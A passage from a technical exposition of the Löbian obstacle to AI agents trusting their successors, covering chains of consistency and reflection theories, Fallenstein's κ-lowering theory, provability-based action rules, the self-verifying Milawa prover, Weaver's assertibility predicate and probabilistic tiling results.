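By Gödel's second theorem, EA + D is inconsistent, so EA refutes D. As EA is sound, there is no such sequence.

For 1-consistency the argument breaks down at line 3, because a 1-consistent theory is only guaranteed to stay consistent when we add true Π1 sentences, and F is Π2. This also explains why the proofs that the Vₙ are 1-consistent have to become so long. If the proof for Vₙ₊₁ never needed more than, say, 2ⁿ plus a billion symbols, we could build that limit into F. F would then be Π1, and the argument would rule out the sequence of Vₙ as well.

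The theorem doesn't rule out finite chains, including those that start from a transfinite level. But if a program determines the theories of an endless chain, and each agent proves that the next is 2-consistent, at least one of the theories is not 2-consistent. If Tₙ is 2-consistent, so is Tₙ₊₁, because the 2-consistency of Tₙ₊₁ is a Π3 sentence, and any Π3 sentence that a 2-consistent theory proves is true. If the first theory were 2-consistent, all the others would be too, so the first theory is not 2-consistent.

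Pakhomov and Walsh also consider trust in Π¹₁ sentences, which are claims about all sets of natural numbers. ACA₀ is a system that can express statements about such sets and has the same arithmetical theorems as PA. There is no endless descent among extensions of ACA₀ whose Π¹₁ theorems are all true, even in sequences that no program could list.

### Sequences that no program can list

Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem about 2-consistency covers only sequences that a program can list. If the theories in a chain depend on observations that no program can predict, the sequence may not be computable, even though each theory in it is. Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov independently asked whether an endless sequence for 2-consistency exists if the program can consult an oracle for the halting problem, which reveals whether any given program eventually stops.

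Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how a formula describes the sequence. The formula can state which sentences are axioms of Tₙ, or it can pick out a program that lists them. In the second case, trust in Tₙ₊₁ can take two forms. Tₙ can prove that whatever program fits the description lists a 2-consistent theory, or that the actual program does. The table gives their results for 2-consistency.

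| What the formula describes | What each theory proves | An endless sequence exists for some formula that is | No endless sequence exists for any formula that is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The axioms of each theory | The axioms that fit the description are 2-consistent | Π1 | Σ1 |
| A program for each theory | Any program that fits the description lists a 2-consistent theory | Π2 | Σ2 |
| A program for each theory | The actual next program lists a 2-consistent theory, and some program fits the description | none given | Σ2 |

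A sequence that a program can compute with the halting oracle has a Σ2 description. So if the sequence consists of programs, the answer to the question is no, at least when each theory also proves that there is a next program.

The positive results are of little use to a parent. In the first row, for example, the description of the axioms is Π1, so a search can show that a sentence is not an axiom of the next theory, but in general no search can confirm that it is one. A parent could trust "the theory that fits this description" without being able to tell which proof checker to install. To build a successor, the parent needs a particular program and a proof that this program's axioms are trustworthy, which is the case in the last row.

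### Safe for κ steps

In all these chains, every agent has weaker axioms than its parent. Fallenstein also devised a theory that all the agents can share. It extends PA by a constant symbol κ, which stands for a natural number that the axioms do not specify. Call the theory K. For each formula φ(κ), it has the axiom

if κ > 0 and □_K φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)

So K trusts its own proofs, but only after lowering κ by 1. Induction shows that K's axioms are true whatever number κ stands for:

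1. If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition "κ > 0" is false.
2. Suppose all the axioms are true when κ is n. Then every theorem of K is true when κ is n. If K proves φ(κ), it follows that φ(n) is true.
3. This is what the new axioms state when κ is n + 1, so they are true for n + 1 as well.

Löb's theorem does not make K inconsistent, because the theorem applies only if K proves □φ → φ, with the same sentence on both sides. If κ does not occur in φ, lowering κ leaves φ unchanged, so K proves "if κ > 0 and □φ, then φ". But K's axioms are also true when κ is 0, so K does not prove κ > 0 and therefore does not prove □φ → φ.

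To use K, an agent has to adapt its goal. Before it takes an action at step t, it must prove in K that the vault will then stay closed for the κ steps after t. Suppose the action is to build a successor that will take over at step t + 1 and follow the same rule:

1. If κ is 0, the parent has nothing to prove.
2. If κ is greater than 0, the parent first proves directly that the vault is closed at step t + 1.
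3. The successor acts only if K proves that the vault will then stay closed for the κ steps after t + 1.
4. By the axiom for K, the vault stays closed for at least κ − 1 steps after t + 1.
5. Together with step t + 1 itself, this makes κ steps after t.

(As before, the axiom needs a variable for the successor's action, and ∅ covers the case where the successor does nothing.)

The parent has proved what its rule requires, and the successor has the same axioms and the same rule, so the successor can build its own successor in the same way, and so on without end. Each agent guarantees only κ steps, but K's theorems are true for every value of κ. Someone who accepts the soundness argument can therefore conclude that the vault stays closed for any number of steps, so it is never opened. This can't in general be proved in K, because within K the symbol κ stands for a single number.

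Agents that use K do not forever put off pressing the lever. The statement "the lever is pressed at some time" does not contain κ, so the agent would have to prove it for κ = 0 as well, where K gives the agent no reason to trust its successor's proof. The agent therefore has to press the lever itself or prove in some other way that the lever will be pressed.

Some goals beyond Π1 fit this method, such as "every request that arrives in the next κ steps is eventually answered". Each agent can deal with the request that arrives at the next step and rely on its successor for the κ − 1 steps after that. But it must prove, without trusting the successor, that this first request will be answered. It could do this by starting a server that no later agent can stop.

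The chains compare as follows, if ZFC and the other theories in the conditions are sound:

| What each agent trusts about the next theory | Can the chain be endless? | Are the theories sound? | Goals the chain covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is consistent (Tₙ) | Yes | Yes | Π1 goals, such as "the vault is never opened" |
| It is 1-consistent (Vₙ) | Yes, but some proofs of trust are extremely long | Yes | Also Σ1 and Π2 goals, such as "the lever is pressed at some time" and "every request is eventually answered" |
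| It is 2-consistent | Not if a program lists the theories and they are 2-consistent | In finite chains, they can be | Also Σ2 and Π3 goals, such as "from some day on, the machine never breaks down", but only in finite chains |
| It is sound, by full reflection (Uₙ) | Yes | No, they are not even 1-consistent | Only Π1 goals, because the theories are consistent |
| Its theorems hold with κ lowered by 1 (K) | Yes, with the same axioms throughout | Yes, for every value of κ | Goals that divide into steps, where each agent secures the next step itself |

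## Letting "it is provable" license an action

The successor chains described so far depend on choosing the right axioms. Another proposal keeps the axioms T and changes the rule for acting. In the simplest version that Weaver considers, if a proof of A licenses an action, then a proof of □A licenses it too. An agent that needed a proof of b → G can now act on a proof of □(b → G) instead.

### Reports from a prover and proofs too long to write

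Suppose the agent finds a theorem prover that uses T and displays a sentence only after it has proved it. *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a post written during a MIRI workshop on these problems, works through this case. The display shows a lemma A, and the agent has already proved that if A is true, action b reaches the goal. It can then argue:

1. □A. This follows from the prover's design and what is on the display.
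2. □(A → (b → G)). The agent has proved the part in brackets, so it can prove that this part is provable.
3. □(b → G). This follows from lines 1 and 2.

Under the new rule, line 3 licenses b, so the agent no longer has to check the prover's proof for itself.

The new rule also helps when a proof is too long to write out. PA proves "for every m, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence from m reaches 0". Substituting an enormous number for m gives a short proof that PA proves this for that number, but the PA proof itself may be far too long for any real machine to write out. An idealised agent with unlimited time could write it out, so this second repair matters only to agents with limited resources.

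### What the designers have to believe

Suppose T proves □φ and the agent acts on it. The designers need two steps to conclude that φ is true:

1. The sentence □φ is Σ1. If T is Σ1-sound, □φ is true, so T really does prove φ.
2. If T is also right about φ, then φ is true.

The agent proves neither step. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* justifies the first by appealing to our own belief that everything PA proves is true.

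Consistency is not enough for the first step, even if the goal is only to keep the vault closed. Let T be PA + not-Con(PA). T proves that PA proves 0 = 1, and every PA-proof is also a T-proof, so T proves □(0 = 1) and therefore □φ for every φ. Under the original rule, an agent with these axioms could guard the vault safely, because a consistent theory proves no false Π1 sentence. Under the new rule, it may take any action, including opening the vault. So for a Π1 goal, the new rule requires trust that the agent's axioms are 1-consistent, where the original rule required only trust that they are consistent.

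### A rule of inference and a schema

The new way of acting amounts to using the rule of inference "from a proof of □φ, infer φ". This rule is much weaker than the similar-looking reflection schema □φ → φ, because an agent can apply the rule only after it has proved □φ outright. The agent can use the schema even when □φ is only a supposition, as in "if the successor takes b, then □(b → G)". The parent's derivation needs to use the schema this way, because the parent has not proved that the successor will take b.

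If T is Σ1-sound, adding the rule to T gives no new theorems. Take the first use of the rule in any proof. The line □φ just before it is a theorem of T, so by Σ1-soundness φ has an ordinary T-proof, which we can insert in place of the rule. Repeating this removes every use. So a Σ1-sound T proves □φ exactly when it proves φ, although it proves □φ → φ only in those same cases. If the vault's fate is undecided in T, the rule never applies to it, whereas the schema would settle it by Löb's theorem.

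T cannot prove in general that the rule is harmless. For a given φ, that claim is

□□φ → □φ

This is the reflection sentence for □φ, so by Löb's theorem T proves it only if T already proves □φ. When φ is 0 = 1, T would have to prove its own inconsistency, which no Σ1-sound theory does. An agent that reasons in T therefore cannot know that the rule adds nothing, though its designers can.

### Milawa

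The theorem prover Milawa uses this rule in practice. *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) starts from a proof checker called Level 1, which accepts only proofs made of the most primitive steps. Level 1 is simple enough for people to check by reading it, but the proofs it accepts are very long. Ten more checkers, Levels 2 to 11, accept larger steps, such as rewriting a formula with a library of rules.

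Milawa's core program, its kernel, can switch to a new checker while it is running. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe the condition. The user must first prove a "fidelity claim", which is roughly

for every x, if the new checker accepts x, then some Level 1 proof has the same conclusion as x

Davis first used Level 11, without yet trusting it, to find proofs of the fidelity claims for all the levels. He then translated the proofs mechanically, so that Level 1 checks the claim about Level 2, Level 2 checks the claim about Level 3, and so on. Anyone who trusts Level 1 can therefore trust Level 11. Moore points out in *Milawa* that nobody has to produce the long Level 1 proofs, because Davis proved that they exist.

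Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the conclusion of the fidelity claim is "φ has a Level 1 proof" (□φ), not φ itself. When Level 11 accepts a proof of φ, running the checker and applying the claim establishes □φ. The kernel then moves from □φ to φ by recording φ as a theorem.

That step is safe only if the fidelity claim is true. The claim is Π2, since it has the form "for every x there is a p", so if Milawa's logic is 1-consistent and proves the claim, the claim is true. Consistency alone is not enough in general, because in a logic that is consistent but not 1-consistent, a new checker could pass the test and still accept sentences that have no Level 1 proof.

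Trust in Level 1 has to come from somewhere else. Davis remarks that a prover's proof of its own fidelity would be no more convincing than a person's answer to the question whether they ever lie. His dissertation relies on an ordinary mathematical argument that the logic is sound. Davis and Myreen later used a separate prover, HOL4, to show three things: that Milawa's logic is sound, that the 1,700 lines of its kernel follow that logic, and that the Lisp system they built to run the kernel executes it correctly. Together these imply that Milawa never proves a false statement, however its users switch checkers. (The proof assumes a model of the processor and leaves out a C program of about 200 lines that allocates memory.)

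### A successor that follows the new rule

Milawa's kernel always compares a new checker with the fixed Level 1. A successor that follows the new rule is harder to approve, because it may act on a proof of either b → G or □(b → G). When it acts on a proof of the second kind, the parent learns only □□(b → G), which has one more box than the parent's rule accepts. If the rule allowed two boxes, the successor could use two as well, and the parent would learn only a statement with three.

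Yudkowsky and Herreshoff examined two more general action rules in their draft and found that both fail. One uses a condition that refers to itself. For each action b, let C(b) be a sentence that T proves equivalent to

b reaches the goal, or T proves C(b)

The agent takes b once it has proved C(b). A successor's proof of C(b) is enough to make C(b) true, so T proves □C(b) → C(b) for every b. This seems to allow any depth of trust, but by Löb's theorem T then proves C(b) for every b, so the agent may take any action, good or bad.

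*Naturalistic trust among AIs* illustrates this kind of failure with a mathematician who believes a theorem because her thesis advisor proved it. The advisor's proof is that her own advisor proved it, and so on through an infinite line of advisors, none of whom worked on the theorem.

The other rule uses iterated provability and lets the agent act on b → G, □(b → G), □□(b → G), and so on, for any finite number of boxes. This is safe if T is sound, because Σ1-soundness lets us remove the boxes one at a time. But the parent does not know how many boxes the successor's proof will have. It can prove only that, for some n, T proves b → G with n boxes in front. This sentence, P, is not one of the sentences that license an action.

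Adding P to the list does not help. A successor that acts on a proof of P lets its parent conclude only □P, but the parent needs P. By Löb's theorem, T proves □P → P only if it already proves P.

The post suggests displaying the number of boxes along with the sentence. A prover that relies on another prover's display of A with the number 1584 may display A only with 1585 or more. Since the number decreases with each step back through the reports, the chain must reach, after finitely many links, a prover that has actually proved A. The axioms stay the same along the chain.

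Counting boxes also lets a parent build successors, at least if everything happens by a fixed deadline in a world without unknown inputs. Let the successor accept up to k boxes and the parent up to k + 1. The parent can argue as follows:

1. If the successor takes b, T proves b → G with at most k boxes in front, so b → G holds with k + 1 boxes in front.
2. If the successor takes b, a bounded computation shows that it does, so b also holds with k + 1 boxes in front. Hence so does G.
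3. If the successor does nothing, the same applies to ∅.
4. If the parent doesn't build, T can prove that by a bounded computation too.
5. In every case, "build → (∅ or G)" holds with k + 1 boxes in front.

Line 5 licenses building. The chain ends after finitely many generations, because each successor accepts fewer boxes than its parent.

### Two patterns that the new rule does not cover

Weaver describes two kinds of theorem that ought to license an action but still do not. In the first, the agent needs "for every n, A(n)" and has proved

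for every n, □A(n)

The server that rings a bell at the end of each Goodstein sequence is an example. PA does not prove that all the sequences end, and since it is Σ1-sound, it does not prove □(all of them end) either. The new rule therefore does not license the agent to act. The obstacle now is that the agent may have no proof of the general statement, rather than that the proof is too long.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some choice of axioms T avoids this, so that T proves "for every n, A(n)" whenever it proves "for every n, □A(n)". Weaver shows that no consistent T containing PA has this property. Let A(n) be "n does not code a T-proof of 0 = 1". T proves "for every n, □A(n)" by considering two cases. If A(n) is true, a bounded check proves it. If A(n) is false, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). The trivial program that Artemov had to exclude from his selector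 proofs uses the same two cases. If T had the property, it would also prove "for every n, A(n)", which is Con(T), and so would be inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem.

The second pattern, which Weaver credits to Cameron Freer, is a proof of

A or □A

If A is true, the action is justified. If A is provable in T (written □A), the action should be justified too. But the agent may be able to prove "A or □A" without being able to prove either one. Suppose a program checks the numbers in order and opens the vault if it finds one that codes a T-proof of 0 = 1. Let A be "the vault is never opened", which is equivalent to Con(T). If T is consistent, A is true. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, so □A is true. T can carry out this argument, so it proves "A or □A". Yet if T is Σ1-sound, it doesn't prove A, □A, □□A, or A preceded by any larger number of boxes.

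In this example, □A is true only if T is inconsistent, and in that case the vault will be opened. An agent that acts on "A or □A" therefore relies on the consistency of T. The same is true of Weaver's example for the first pattern. Accepting these patterns would license actions that no T-proof of b → G could license, whereas the rule for □A licenses nothing new when T is Σ1-sound.

An agent that deleted every "T proves" from a theorem before acting on it could act on a false statement. In Weaver's counterexample, PA proves a version of Gödel's theorem, "if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1". Deleting the references to proof leaves "if Con(PA), then 0 = 1", which is false. Adding a truth predicate for T would not solve the problem either, because the predicate would cover only proofs in the original theory, and the agent would now be reasoning in a larger one.

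### Assertible sentences

Weaver's own solution adds a new predicate to the language. A sentence is *assertible* if it has a perfect rational justification, whether or not some particular formal system contains it. Write ■A for "A is assertible", with □ still reserved for provability. The main axioms are:

- A → ■A. Weaver calls this *capture*.
- If ■(A → B) and ■A, then ■B.
- ■(A or B) holds exactly when ■A or ■B does, and likewise for "and".
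- ■(for every n, A(n)) holds exactly when ■A(n) holds for every n.
- If ■A(n) holds for some n, then ■(for some n, A(n)).

Weaver leaves out the converse of capture, ■A → A, which he calls *release*, because assuming it would mean trusting all justifications at once, including any that use release. For a similar reason he doesn't assume "■A or not ■A", so sentences containing ■ obey intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every sentence is either true or false. One more axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible. The resulting theory is T■, and from here on □ refers to proofs in T■.

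T■ proves the following sentence about itself:

for every sentence A, if □A, then ■A

The argument goes through a proof line by line. The extra axiom makes the other axioms assertible, and capture makes the extra axiom assertible too. The axioms for "if" and "every" then carry assertibility from earlier lines to later ones. T■ also proves ■Con(T■). By Weaver's argument above, T■ proves for every n that "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" is provable. Each of these sentences is then assertible, and so is the general sentence, Con(T■).

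This differs from □A → A because it ends in ■A, and T■ lacks release, the step from ■A back to A. Suppose a sentence L is equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L is true, it is not assertible, but by capture it is assertible, so L is false. With release, ■L would imply L, so since L is false, it could not be assertible. But that is what L states, so L would also be true. Without release, the argument stops at "L is false", and there is no contradiction.

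T■'s theorems about itself are also weak. Weaver notes that the axioms still hold if every sentence is treated as assertible, including 0 = 1. So if T is consistent, T■ cannot prove that any particular sentence is not assertible. T■ does prove that its own consistency is assertible, but this does not rule out that 0 = 1 is assertible too.

The designers can rule this out if they trust that T is sound. Weaver proves that if T is sound, then for any false arithmetical sentence A, T■ does not prove A, ■A, ■■A and so on. The proof builds a collection of false sentences in stages, starting with the false sentences of arithmetic at stage 0 and adding ■A one stage after A. Weaver then checks that no axiom is ever in the collection and that the rules of inference never derive a sentence in it from sentences outside it. Consistency of T would not be enough. If T is PA + not-Con(PA), then T■ proves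 □(0 = 1), and therefore ■(0 = 1).

### Acting on what is assertible

The agent now reasons in T■ and follows what Weaver calls the *box rule*: whatever A licenses, ■A licenses too. This covers all the cases:

- From □A the agent gets ■A.
- From "for every n, □A(n)" it gets "for every n, ■A(n)", and then ■(for every n, A(n)).
- From "A or □A" it gets "■A or ■A", using capture for the first half, and so ■A.

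An agent that starts from PA can therefore act on the claim that every Goodstein sequence ends. It has proved that the claim is assertible, though it has not proved the claim itself. The rule does not delete references to proof inside a conditional, so the false sentence "if Con(PA), then 0 = 1" does not license any action.

This is enough for a helper that only proves theorems. Weaver suggests that an agent could forbid its helper to act, or restrict which parts of its own program it may rewrite. For a successor that acts by itself, Weaver adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with axioms stating that each is one greater than the next. The first agent takes b only if it has proved "if b, then G with κ₁ ■s in front", the second uses κ₂, and so on. The first agent can then reason about the second:

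1. If the second agent takes b, then □(if b, then G with κ₂ ■s in front).
2. The sentence in brackets is therefore assertible.
3. Since the second agent takes b, "b" is assertible too, by capture.
4. So "G with κ₂ ■s in front" is assertible, which is G with κ₁ ■s in front.

All the agents can use the same axioms, and the chain never has to end. But natural numbers cannot decrease forever, so the axioms cannot all hold if every constant is an ordinary natural number. The axioms are still consistent, because any finite set of them can be satisfied together. Weaver assumes without proof that versions of his two theorems hold for this enlarged system. He doubts that the problem as posed has any standard solution.

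The derivation also requires only that the successor follow its rule and take some action. Building the next agent counts as an action. If the goal is for the lever to be pressed at some time, every agent can justify leaving it to the next, and none of them ever presses it.

### Degrees of belief

Other proposals replace proof with degrees of belief. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In 2025 they studied agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action one would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. They showed that, under five assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers an action that rewrites one of its other choices. One assumption is that the agent is certain it will follow its decision rule. Another, "Faith in Joint Argmax", requires it to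 value the choice that a maximising rule will make at least as highly as the best choice it could specify now. Demski and colleagues consider this too strong, because it resembles knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. An undated follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to replace this assumption with an error that averages out to zero as the agent learns, and the post *Coherent Care* mentions plans for a further tiling theorem. Consistency and soundness both have counterparts in this setting. The counterpart of consistency is coherence, which means that no set of bets the agent would accept guarantees it a loss. A coherent agent can still misjudge its later choices, so the theorem also needs a counterpart of soundness, which is the assumption that the agent's estimates of those choices are good enough.
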